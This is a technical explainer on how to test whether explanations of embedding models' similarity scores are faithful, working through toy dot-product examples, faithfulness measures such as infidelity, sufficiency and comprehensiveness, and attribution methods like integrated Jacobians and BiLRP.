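# Testing whether explanations of embedding models are faithful to the model's similarity scores

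## How embedding models score similarity and what explaining a score means

An embedding model, or encoder, is a neural network that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of related inputs, such as a question and a passage that answers it, closer together and moves those of unrelated inputs apart. After training, a program can calculate a similarity score for any two inputs from their embeddings.

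Search engines rank documents by these scores. A face verification system at a border gate lets a traveller through if the embedding of the camera image scores high enough against the embedding of the passport photograph, and models that match images to captions score each picture against each candidate sentence. People eventually ask why a particular score is high or low. This is hard to read from the embeddings directly because, as *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) points out, their axes do not correspond to any quantity the user knows. Unlike a classifier output such as the probability of "cat", the 211th coordinate of a sentence embedding is not a named quantity.

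Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a score after the model has produced it. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) surveys these methods for text. Such an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately represents how the model arrives at its score. It is hard to test, partly because it is easy to confuse with several related questions.

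### How two inputs become one number

Most large search systems use a dual encoder, which embeds the two inputs separately. Call the inputs x and y, and the encoders f and g. The simplest score is the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

s(x, y) = f(x) · g(y) = f₁(x)g₁(y) + f₂(x)g₂(y) + … + f_d(x)g_d(y)

The dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as on the angle between them, so doubling the length of one vector doubles the score. The cosine removes the effect of length by dividing by the two lengths, where the length ‖v‖ of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates:

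cos(x, y) = f(x) · g(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(y)‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the two embedding vectors. When both inputs are texts, the encoders f and g are often the same network with the same weights, called a Siamese encoder. Image-and-caption models need one network for images and another for captions.

Engineers have the model encode the two texts separately for speed. *Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software toolkit for explaining text similarity, describes how a search service encodes its documents in advance, stores the vectors, and finds the ones nearest to a new query without comparing the query with every document. However, a whole document has to fit into one vector, which makes the results hard to interpret.

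Because the two inputs meet only in the last multiplication, the effect of a query word on the score depends on the document's embedding. *Why do These Match?* (Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues), a study of image similarity models, gives the example of two garments that count as similar if both have a special button or both lack it. If both have it, masking the button in one photograph lowers the score, but masking it in both leaves the score high. The button's importance therefore can't be determined without first deciding what to do with the other photograph.

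### An example small enough to check by hand

Take an encoder that does nothing except add up word vectors. It has three coordinates, and the same encoder handles both texts. The query is "cheap flights Paris", with these vectors:

- cheap (1, 0, 0)
- flights (0, 2, 0)
- Paris (0, 0, 1)

The document is "low-cost airfare Rome":

- low-cost (1, 0, 0)
- airfare (0, 2, 0)
- Rome (0, 0, −0.5)

The query's embedding is the sum (1, 2, 1) and the document's is (1, 2, −0.5). Their dot product is 1 + 4 − 0.5 = 4.5. Their lengths are √6 and √5.25, which multiply to about 5.61, so the cosine is 4.5 / 5.61, or about 0.80.

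Because each embedding is a plain sum, the dot product of the two embeddings expands into nine smaller dot products, one for each pairing of a query word with a document word:

| | low-cost | airfare | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cheap** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **flights** | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Paris** | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The entries add up to exactly 4.5. Dividing each by 5.61 gives 0.18, 0.71 and −0.09, which add up to the cosine, although 5.61 depends on every word in both texts. No real encoder is this simple, but the example can show where a method or a test goes wrong because the correct explanation of its dot product is known in advance.

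### What the explanations look like

A one-input attribution holds one input fixed and gives each part of the other a number for its contribution to the score. With the document fixed, "cheap" gets 1, "flights" gets 4 and "Paris" gets −0.5. For a photograph, the numbers are usually shown as a heat map.

A pair attribution assigns a number to each pairing of a part of one input with a part of the other, as in the table above. Multiplying word vectors isn't enough to produce such a table for a real encoder, so methods such as integrated Jacobians and BiLRP compute it from the network's internals.

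A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a weighted count of matching words, fitted to reproduce the encoder's scores near one pair of texts or across a whole collection. The user then studies the surrogate instead of the encoder.

A concept explanation splits an embedding into named or learned features, often sparse ones in recent work, and explains the score in terms of them. Plummer and colleagues argue for a similar approach, using the example of a model that matches a necklace to a ring. Because the necklace is the only object in its picture, a heat map can only highlight the necklace, so the attribute "golden" is more informative to the user.

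The last kind aligns final-layer token vectors, which are the vectors a text encoder produces for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) just before it merges them into one embedding. It compares each token vector of one text with each token vector of the other and shows the strongest matches.

Even a one-input attribution requires choosing what to multiply the embedding by. To explain an embedding without a second input, Crabbé and van der Schaar take its dot product with itself. For the toy query, that gives 1 for "cheap", 4 for "flights" and 1 for "Paris", six in total. Against the Rome document, "Paris" had −0.5. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first explains the query's embedding rather than its score against the Rome document, so a reader who uses it to explain that score will get the sign of "Paris" wrong.

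With real models, the tables are larger and no longer exact. In their toolkit paper, Opitz and colleagues compare an English sentence about a dog running after a kitten with a German version of it. The cosine is 0.82, and the entries of the word-pair table add up to approximately that. After a further step thins out the table, the remaining links join "dog" to "Hund" and "kitten" to "Katze". They also applied the method to a search model and summed its attributions for each word of the retrieved passages. For stop words (words like "the" and "of"), 97.6 percent of the attributions fell within 0.05 of zero, while those for content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. They conclude that the model has learned to ignore stop words. They may well be right, but the attributions support this conclusion only if they are faithful to the model.

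### Why matching token vectors can mislead

Alignments take little compute and tend to look sensible, but a token's final vector doesn't represent that token alone. Modern text encoders are transformers, networks in which every layer updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens in the text. By the last layer, the vector for "Paris" also carries some information from "cheap" and "flights". Opitz and colleagues raise this weakness of alignments in their survey.

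*On Identifiability in Transformers* measures this mixing with a gradient-based method that estimates how much each input token contributes to each hidden vector. It reports that a token's contribution to its own vector falls steadily with depth but typically remains the largest single contribution, and that most of the added context comes from nearby words. One could take this as evidence that matched vectors still roughly represent matched words.

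The toy example shows why that is not safe. Suppose we add a layer that replaces each word's vector with half of itself plus a quarter of each of the other two words' vectors in its text. "Paris" becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0.5) and "Rome" becomes (0.25, 0.5, −0.25). Each text's vectors still sum to the same embedding, so the score is still 4.5, and the word "Paris" still lowers it by half a point. But the dot product of the two new vectors is about +0.19. An alignment would therefore show Paris and Rome as a mild match, because each vector now contains a share of the flight vocabulary, even though the largest share still comes from its own word. All nine products are now positive, and they still add up to 4.5. The grid accurately describes the final-layer vectors, but it gives a false account of which words raised the score.

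### Four questions that get confused

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people or matches their own reasons. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If we asked people which words mattered to them and presented their answers as the model's explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model. Lyu and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, so researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run.

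We can ask two more related questions about a similarity score: whether it is right for the task, and whether it agrees with people's ratings of how similar the two texts are. In the flights example, each of the four questions has a different answer.

The word-pair table is faithful by construction. It is probably not very plausible, since a traveller would expect the wrong destination to count for much more than −0.5 when flights and airfare count for 4. The score is wrong for the task if 0.80 puts a page about Rome at the top of a search for Paris. The model might still agree with human raters, who might well call the two phrases fairly similar.

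Human ratings also depend on what raters are asked to judge. In the toolkit paper, Opitz and colleagues examined two standard collections of sentence pairs, one rated for similarity and the other for relatedness. Differences in named entities and negation predicted the similarity ratings better than the relatedness ratings. Swapping Paris for Rome would presumably lower a similarity rating more than a relatedness rating, even though the model and any explanation of it stayed the same.

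Plausibility is a poor substitute for faithfulness, though a tempting one because it is easy to measure. The same toolkit paper converts word-pair matrices from multilingual models into yes-or-no links and compares them with word alignments made by people. It measures agreement with F1, which combines the share of links that are correct with the share of correct links found. For one model, XLM-R, changing only the conversion rule raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.49, while the model and its scores stayed the same. Opitz and colleagues used the comparison to study whether multilingual models develop word alignments without supervision, which is reasonable, but it can't test whether an explanation is faithful.

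This confusion can cause harm. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and others trained a model to put very little attention weight (the weight a transformer gives one token when updating another) on words such as "he" and "she". The model still relied on gender for its predictions, so anyone who took the attention weights as an explanation would have wrongly concluded that it was unbiased.

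Lyu and colleagues, following Jacovi and Goldberg, draw two rules for faithfulness tests from cases like these. The tests should not ask people to judge the quality of an explanation, because people need the explanation precisely because they do not know how the model works. The tests also should not use the correct answers for the examples, because a faithful method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. The second rule matters a lot for embedding models, since the survey of text-similarity explanation covers evidence that some of them miss negation or rely mostly on nouns. If a model gives two sentences nearly the same embedding although one contains "not", a faithful attribution has to give "not" almost no weight, and a reader who knows English will think the attribution is wrong.

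An odd explanation can thus mean either that the explanation is unfaithful or that the model is odd. If the toy encoder gives the full stop the vector (3, 0, 0) and both texts end with one, the score rises to 19.5, and 15 of that comes from products that involve a full stop. A table that credits punctuation with about three quarters of the score would then be exactly faithful to the model, even though it looks like a bug.

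*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) applies BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a medical relative of the image-and-caption model CLIP, to find out why it gives pairs of COVID-positive images high similarity. The explanation pointed to text-like annotations that appear in both images, rather than the signs of disease a doctor would look for. Similarly, general-purpose image models' similarity scores for ordinary photographs depended on logos or on people in the background. A doctor who dismissed the PubMedCLIP explanation as medically absurd would have missed a warning about the model. But the heat map alone can't establish that the score depends on the annotations. The direct check is to blank them out and see whether the score falls.

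## Deciding what the explanation claims and which score to test

Testing a heat map by blanking out the annotations requires deciding whether to blank them in one image or both, which score should fall, and what result would count against the heat map. These decisions depend on what the heat map is supposed to mean. A bright patch over an annotation could mean that the score would collapse without it, or that the annotation alone would be enough to produce the score. One of these claims can be true of a model while the other is false.

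Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat heat maps as claims about which parts of an input matter most, which a tester can then try to refute. Looking through the tests in use, they found three assumptions that testers rely on, which they list without vouching for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
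- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Under the assumption about two models, we can quickly refute a method by finding two models that make identical predictions but get different explanations from it. The mixing layer in the previous section provides such a pair for token alignment, because it changed the alignment but not the score. This counts against the alignment only if it is meant to show which words raised the score, so even this test requires stating what the explanation is meant to show.

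Readers may also take an explanation to mean more than it guarantees. For this reason, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls the usual requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Its main example is a two-stage classifier. One network selects words from a review, and a second network uses only those words to classify the review as positive or negative. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because they are the second network's only input. But the first network could classify the review itself and encode the result in its selection, for instance by choosing words near the beginning for "positive" and near the end for "negative".

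To test whether the selections carried such a code, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict the classifier's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For one classifier of film reviews, its predictions were correct 69 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the second network uses the positions. But the result leaves open whether the meaning of the selected words led to the decision, as most readers would assume.

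### What goes into a faithfulness measure

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out what a tester has to choose. In their account, a measure consists of a set of comparisons between the original input and altered versions of it, a rule for assessing the model's response to each, and a way of combining the assessments into one number. In symbols:

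Faith(e; x, s) = A[ ℓ(ω; s) ], with comparisons ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the input and s is the model's score. The tester chooses comparisons using the distribution ν, assesses each one with ℓ, and combines the results with A, usually the mean.

Three well-known measures show how much room this leaves. Yeh and others proposed infidelity for attributions. The idea is that an attribution φ predicts how far the score will drop when the tester subtracts a perturbation I from the input. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

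INFD(φ) = mean over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

DeYoung and others proposed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for a rationale R, a set of parts with no numbers attached. R is often the few parts with the highest attributions.

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

A faithful explanation should have low infidelity, a low sufficiency value (the score stays high with the rationale alone) and a high comprehensiveness value (the score falls when the rationale is removed).

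In the flights example, with the Rome document as the fixed partner, deleting "cheap" lowers the dot product by 1, deleting "flights" lowers it by 4, and deleting "Paris" raises it by 0.5. The attribution (1, 4, −0.5) matches all three changes, so its infidelity is zero for single deletions. If the rationale is "flights", keeping only that word leaves a score of 4, so sufficiency is 0.5. Deleting it leaves a score of 0.5, so comprehensiveness is 4.

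The result also depends on how the assessments are combined. Another measure that Shanklin and colleagues analyse is the correlation between the predicted and observed drops. If we double every number in the attribution, to (2, 8, −1), the correlation stays perfect while infidelity rises from 0 to 5.75. That rise should matter to someone who reads the numbers as amounts, but not to someone who reads them as relative weights.

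Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is an input with four parts and a score of 20. Deleting part 1 lowers the score to 8, while deleting part 2, 3 or 4 lowers it only to 17, 18 or 19. With just two parts left, the score is 1 for parts 1 and 2, 7 for parts 2 and 3, 6 for parts 3 and 4, and 5 for parts 1 and 4. They compare three attributions, using single deletions for infidelity and the top two parts of each attribution as its rationale:

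| Attribution | Top two parts | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each of the three measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The one in the top row has a perfect infidelity score but is the worst of the three on the other two measures.

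Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree in this example because the parts work in combination. Part 1 adds 12 to the score when the other three are present, but only 1 when part 2 is the only other part. Sampling error and a badly behaved model are not the cause, since the example has no noise and deleting a part never raises the score. If the parts' contributions added up, as the words' contributions do in the toy dot product, the two measures would agree about any two rationales of the same size, because any score missing from a rationale would be in the remainder.

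Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that is incompletely specified. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a set of words can be read as "the score depends on these" or "these are enough", and the word "faithful" doesn't specify which. They argue that the intended use should determine the reading. Their analysis covers predictions about a single input, where s is naturally the score of the predicted class. A similarity score has a second input, and several numbers could serve as s, so there is more to specify.

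### Single parts or pairs of parts

Suppose each input has one feature, a in the first and b in the second. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the score is s = a·b. The garments with the special button are a case of this, with +1 for having the button and −1 for lacking it. Averaging over the partner gives:

a = +1: ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0

a = −1: ½(−1) + ½(+1) = 0

So a has no effect on average, and by the same calculation neither does b, though together they determine the score exactly. An attribution that reported average effects over many partners would give both features zero, which is correct for the averages but useless for explaining any particular score.

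If we fix the document y, its embedding g(y) is a constant and the score f(x)·g(y) is an ordinary function of the query x, so any of the measures above applies. For example, flipping a from +1 to −1 lowers the score by 2 when b is fixed at +1, and raises it by 2 when b is fixed at −1. Opitz and colleagues conclude in their survey that attributions to single features do not suffice for similarity models, because the two embeddings multiply. That is right if the question is how the inputs combine, but too strong if one input is fixed.

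A one-input map can therefore show how the words of a query affect its score against one particular document. It can't show which words in the document they interact with, or how they would affect the query's score against a different document.

A pair attribution is meant to supply those links, so it needs a stronger test. For the dog and kitten sentences from the previous section, one table might give 1 point each to the pairs "dog" and "Hund" and "kitten" and "Katze", while another might give 1 point each to "dog" and "Katze" and "kitten" and "Hund". Every word totals 1 in both tables, so a test that checks only each word's total gives the same result for both. To distinguish them, the tester has to change both texts together.

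Collapsing pairs into a single list of important words causes a different problem. "Flights" and "airfare" jointly contribute 4 to the toy score. If we give each word 4, we count the contribution twice. If we give each word 2, the total is right, but deleting either word still lowers the score by 4.

Shanklin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in credit decisions, where American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Splitting the joint effect evenly gives the first two factors 2 each, so a letter listing the top two reasons would omit both. Yet correcting either one would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. The split adds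 up to the correct total, but it is a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

### Which number to test

Systems that use embeddings act on different numbers, and a word can matter to one of them and hardly at all to another. Add a second document to the flights example, "low-cost hotel Paris", with the vector (0, 0.5, 0) for "hotel". Its embedding is (1, 0.5, 1) and its dot product with the query is 3, so the Rome document ranks first with 4.5. Suppose also that a cosine of at least 0.7 counts as a match. Deleting one query word at a time then has these effects for the Rome document:

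| Deleted word | Dot product (was 4.5) | Cosine (was 0.80) | Still a match? | Rank by dot product (was 1st) | Distance the query's embedding moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 3.5 | 0.68 | no | 1st | 1 |
| flights | 0.5 | 0.15 | no | 2nd | 2 |
| Paris | 5.0 | 0.98 | yes | 1st | 1 |

Deleting "cheap" changes the dot product twice as much as deleting "Paris". Deleting "Paris" has the larger effect on the cosine, because deleting either word also shortens the query's vector, which raises the cosine. The match depends on "cheap" but not on "Paris", and of the three words only "flights" affects the rank. An attribution that is exactly right for one column would fail a test based on another.

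Unlike the other columns, the last one doesn't distinguish deleting "cheap" from deleting "Paris". The embedding moves equally far in both cases, though one deletion lowers the score and the other raises it. An embedding can even move a long way without changing the score at all. Suppose the partner embedding has length one, and two other vectors of length one lie in the same plane, one 30 degrees to each side of it. Both have a cosine of 0.866 with the partner, but the angle between them is 60 degrees, so they are a distance of 1 apart. If deleting a word moved an embedding from one of these positions to the other, the score would still be 0.866.

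A small movement is more informative. When an embedding moves from a to a′, its dot product with a partner b changes by (a′ − a)·b, which can't exceed ‖a′ − a‖ ‖b‖ in size. An embedding that hardly moves therefore keeps nearly the same score.

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) measured movement of this kind to test BiLRP, the method behind the PubMedCLIP finding in the previous section. BiLRP traces each coordinate of the two embeddings back through the network to the input tokens and combines the results into a table of scores for token pairs. They summed each token's scores over the tokens of the other sentence, which gave one number per token. Starting from a blank version of one sentence, they restored its tokens from the highest number to the lowest, about 4 percent at a time. At each step they measured the Euclidean distance between the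 embedding of the partly restored sentence and that of the complete one. They then did the same for the other sentence. A small area under the curve of these distances means that the embedding got close to its final position early.

They ran this with four models on 1,379 general sentence pairs and 100 biomedical ones. BiLRP had the smallest area in every case, and the differences were statistically significant. For BERT on the general pairs, the areas were:

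- BiLRP: 7.80
- random order: 10.28
- matching token vectors: 10.86
- a method based on second derivatives: 10.97

With SGPT, a model from the GPT family, the lead was much smaller, at 22.70 against 23.22 for the runner-up.

This is good evidence that BiLRP finds tokens that strongly affect a sentence's embedding. Vasileiou and Eberle also present it as a test of faithfulness to the model's predictions, but the evidence for that is weaker because they never measured the similarity score. Once the restored embedding is very close to the original, the score must be close to its original value too. However, the area covers the whole curve, including the part where the distance is still large and the score could be either back to its original value or far from it.

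The test also uses the same target whatever the partner is, although a good explanation of a similarity score should change with the partner. A method that ignored the partner and picked the tokens that shape the sentence's embedding might do just as well. Because of the summing, a table that linked "dog" to "Katze" could pass as easily as one that linked it to "Hund". Recording the dot product with the actual partner at each step would have taken almost no extra work and would have tested the score, though still not the links.

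### Which pairs to test

A measure gives one number for one pair of inputs. To judge a method, the tester averages over many pairs, and the average depends on which pairs are included. For example, *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) measures consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. It tests a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, with the records divided into two groups that have different shares of high earners. The most consistent of four methods was Anchors, which explains a prediction by a rule, in one group (0.934) and SHAP, an attribution method, in the other (0.885). This wasn't an embedding model, and consistency isn't one of the measures above, but there's no reason to expect averages over text pairs to be less sensitive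 to the sample.

High-scoring and low-scoring pairs seem to differ in the kinds of words the model links. Vasileiou and Eberle used BiLRP to compare the biomedical pairs in the top and bottom quarters of predicted similarity. In the top quarter, the strongest links for BERT and its relative SBERT were mostly between identical or nearly identical words, such as "leukemia" and "leukemia". The bottom quarter also had looser links, such as "nucleotides" with "rna" and "mutations" with "found". If BiLRP's explanations are accurate, a test that uses only high-scoring pairs mostly checks whether a method can spot repeated words.

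If two texts have almost nothing in common, their similarity score can't fall much, so comprehensiveness will be small whatever the rationale is. Shanklin and colleagues require the score s to be higher when the output being explained is more strongly supported. To explain why a border gate rejected a traveller, the tester should therefore use the negative of the similarity score and look for regions whose removal makes the two faces more similar.

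For claims about match decisions, the informative pairs are those near the threshold. Most pairs of strangers score so far below it that no single region could change the outcome, so a test on random pairs would make almost every region look irrelevant. But a method that does well near the threshold may do badly elsewhere, and a single average would hide this, so it is better to report high, low and near-threshold pairs separately. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or part of the input space. They think it is too easy to refute any method with a counterexample, since every explanation leaves out some information about the model.

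Often the user's question isn't about a single score in the first place. Among the questions that Opitz and colleagues want explanations of search results to answer is why a particular document was left out, which is a question about the documents that beat it. Jacovi and Goldberg, drawing on research into how people explain things to each other, argue that explanations have to be contrastive in this way to mean much to the reader. For a dot product, the quantity to test is then the difference between two scores:

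s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) = f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₂))

In the flights example, this gives a different answer from the explanation of either score:

| Query word | Score of the Rome document | Score of the Paris hotel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| flights | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Paris | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

"Cheap" makes the second-largest contribution to the Rome document's score but contributes nothing to its lead over the hotel document. "Paris" counts for three times as much in the comparison as in the Rome document's own score. To test whether an explanation of the ranking is faithful, a tester should delete words and measure how the lead changes, because a word that raises both scores equally would look important in a test of either score alone.

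The tester also has to choose what to compare with. Shanklin and colleagues discuss this choice for the letters that tell credit applicants why a lender refused them instead of approving them. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo illustrated their method for writing such letters by comparing the applicant with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for comparing with someone who only just qualified, since that is the standard the applicant failed to meet. They note that an example in the official guidance also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. By the same reasoning, if a search page shows ten results and a document came eleventh, an explanation of why it is missing should compare it with the tenth result. Comparing it with the top result could pick out words that had nothing to do with why it missed the page.

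## Checking that the contributions add up to the score

After choosing a target, such as one document's score or its lead over another, a tester can check an attribution without deleting anything from the inputs. If the attribution divides the target among the parts of the inputs, its numbers should add up to the target. This property is called completeness, or conservation in research on relevance propagation, which traces an output back through a network layer by layer.

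The entries of the word table in the flights example add up to the score by construction. Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP are designed to achieve the same for real encoders. Both methods first compute how much each part of a text contributes to each coordinate of its embedding. They then multiply the results for the two texts coordinate by coordinate, as the dot product does.

### Building the table from derivatives

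Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, build the table from the encoder's derivatives, which measure how fast each coordinate of the embedding changes as each input number changes. The method needs a reference input for each side, which should carry no information. For text they use a row of padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. Call the references r (for x) and q (for y). The derivation starts from four scores:

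D = s(x, y) − s(r, y) − s(x, q) + s(r, q)

The first two terms give the effect of replacing the blank r with the real input x when the partner is y. The last two subtract the same effect when the partner is the blank q. D is therefore the part of the effect that depends on the partner being y rather than q. If every score that involves r or q is zero, D equals s(x, y).

The next step uses the fact that the difference between two values of a function is the integral of its derivative. Applying this once for each input gives a double integral:

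D = Σ over i, j of ∫∫ ∂²s(u, v)/∂u_i∂v_j du_i dv_j

Here u runs from r to x, v runs from q to y, and i and j number the individual values in each input. The score is the sum of f_k(u)g_k(v) over the coordinates k. Since f doesn't depend on v and g doesn't depend on u, the double integral splits into two single ones for each coordinate:

D = Σ over k of [ Σ over i of ∫ ∂f_k/∂u_i du_i ] × [ Σ over j of ∫ ∂g_k/∂v_j dv_j ]

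A model that reads both inputs together would not allow this split.

It remains to choose a path from each reference to its input, and Möller and colleagues take the straight line. Along that line the factor x_i − r_i is constant and comes out of the integral, which leaves an average derivative:

J_ki = average of ∂f_k/∂u_i over the points r + α(x − r), with α from 0 to 1

The table of all a network's derivatives at one point is its Jacobian, so J is an integrated Jacobian. With J′ for the same averages in the other encoder, the pair matrix is:

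A_ij = (x_i − r_i) (y_j − q_j) × Σ over k of J_ki J′_kj

The entries of A add up to D exactly. A transformer represents each token by a vector of several hundred numbers, so i and j index the entries of those vectors. Adding up the entries of A for each pair of tokens gives a table with one number per pair. For the toy encoder, with zero vectors as references, the derivatives are constant and the result is the familiar table of nine products.

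A computer can't evaluate the derivative at every point of the line, so it averages over N equally spaced points. One point isn't enough. Suppose an encoder has a single coordinate equal to the square of its input, the input is 2 and the reference is 0. The coordinate and its derivative at the input are then both 4. Multiplying that derivative by the distance from the reference gives 8, twice the correct value. The average derivative along the line is 2, and multiplying it by the same distance gives the correct 4. With N points the estimate is 4 + 4/N, or 4.4 with ten points and 4.08 with fifty.

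*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extends the derivation to image-and-caption models, where the two encoders differ and the reference image is black. It also shows that an earlier method, Interaction-CAM, is the special case that uses a single point (N = 1) and zeros as references. The paper calls a single point the worst possible approximation, and the squaring encoder example supports this.

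### Tracing each coordinate back through the layers

BiLRP reaches a pair matrix without a path. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start with one coordinate of the embedding and treat its value as an amount of relevance to pass back. Each neuron divides the relevance it holds among the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each of them contributed. For neuron j in one layer and the neurons k in the layer above, the rule is:

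R_j = Σ over k of R_k × a_j ρ(w_jk) / Σ over j′ of a_j′ ρ(w_j′k)

Here a_j is the neuron's activation and w_jk is the weight on its connection to k. The function ρ(w) leaves negative weights unchanged and multiplies positive ones by 1 + γ, for a γ the user chooses.

When the relevance reaches the input, each part i has an amount R_im for coordinate m. The procedure then runs for every coordinate of both embeddings, and the last step multiplies and adds:

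R_ii′ = Σ over m of R_im × R_i′m

In the flights example, the second coordinate of both embeddings is 2. All of it comes from "flights" in the query and from "airfare" in the document. Multiplying the two coordinates gives the 4 in the table.

The shares that a neuron passes down add up to one, so the total relevance that reaches the input for a coordinate still equals that coordinate. Multiplying and summing then reproduces the dot product. Eberle and colleagues prove this for rectifier networks without biases. A rectifier neuron outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A bias is a constant a neuron adds whatever the input is, so it doesn't belong to any part of the input.

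Changing γ changes the individual contributions but not their sum. Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 receives +3 from one neuron and −1 from another. With γ = 0, it passes back 3 and −1. With γ = 1, the positive part counts double, so the proportions are 6 to −1 and the neuron passes back 2.4 and −0.4. Both pairs add up to 2, so a user can't choose γ by checking the sum. Eberle and colleagues instead compared values of γ on an artificial digit-matching task with known answers.

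With γ = 0, BiLRP reduces to a simpler method called Hessian × Product, which multiplies derivatives at the input by the input. Interaction-CAM uses the same formula. In a rectifier network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so a derivative at a single point is enough to recover the full value. The squaring encoder and transformers don't have this property. The contributions from this formula can therefore add up exactly to the score for one network and be far from it for another.

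### What breaks the sum in transformers

Vasileiou and Eberle adapted BiLRP to transformers using rules that Ali and others had proposed. They identify three components that break conservation.

The attention mechanism replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of vectors, and it computes the weights from the same vectors. This can inflate the contributions. For example, if an input of 3 serves as both the value and its weight, the output is 9. The derivative with respect to the input is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives a contribution of 18, twice the output. Treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass corrects this, because the derivative is then 3 and the contribution is 9.

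Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so the vector (3, 1) becomes (1, −1). Doubling the input to (6, 2) gives (1, −1) again. Because rescaling the input doesn't change the output, multiplying each entry by the first output's derivative with respect to it and adding the results gives zero, even though the first output is 1. Treating the standard deviation as a constant fixes this. The first entry then contributes 1.5 and the second −0.5, which add up to 1.

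The third component is GeLU, a smooth version of the rectifier for which doubling the input doesn't exactly double the output. Its repair divides relevance in proportion to the activations. None of the repairs changes the embeddings or the score. Vasileiou and Eberle still found a small gap between the summed contributions and the score, which they attributed to biases.

These repairs make the contributions add up again partly by ignoring some of the ways a word can affect the score. Suppose "good" adds 3 to a coordinate at full attention weight, and "not" halves that weight, so the coordinate is 1.5. Holding the weight constant gives "good" 1.5 and "not" 0. Integrating along a straight line from a reference with neither word gives "good" 2.25 and "not" −0.75. Both add up to 1.5, but only the second shows that "not" had any effect. Two explanations that add up correctly could therefore lead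 a user to opposite conclusions about whether the model responds to negation.

### Measuring the gap

The check itself is one subtraction:

gap = | sum of all entries − target |

For integrated Jacobians, part of any gap comes from using too few points on the line, and this part shrinks as N grows. Möller and colleagues measured it for several encoders, including S-MPNet, a twelve-layer sentence encoder. They could start from the token vectors at any layer instead of the words, because the remaining layers are also a function that outputs the score.

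| Model | Layer the entries refer to | Steps (N) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 9 | 50 | 0.005 ± 0.005 |
| S-MPNet | 7 | 1,000 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| S-MPNet | below 7 | 2,500 | not yet converging |
| RoBERTa | input | 2,500 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

An error of 0.005 is negligible next to 0.82, the score of one of Möller and colleagues' example pairs. But the number of steps needed varies greatly between models. RoBERTa is as deep as S-MPNet, yet its gap shrank even at the input. Möller and colleagues attribute the limit of 2,500 steps to computing power, and the mathematics supports this. Still, someone explaining this S-MPNet model with a similar budget can't get a complete table of contributions for the words themselves.

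The layers where an accurate sum takes the least computation are also those where the tokens have mixed the most. Labelling the rows of an accurate layer-9 table with words therefore carries the same risk as matching final-layer token vectors. Moeller and colleagues, who use the second-to-last layer of CLIP with 50 steps, acknowledge that such vectors are not strictly tied to the input at the same position.

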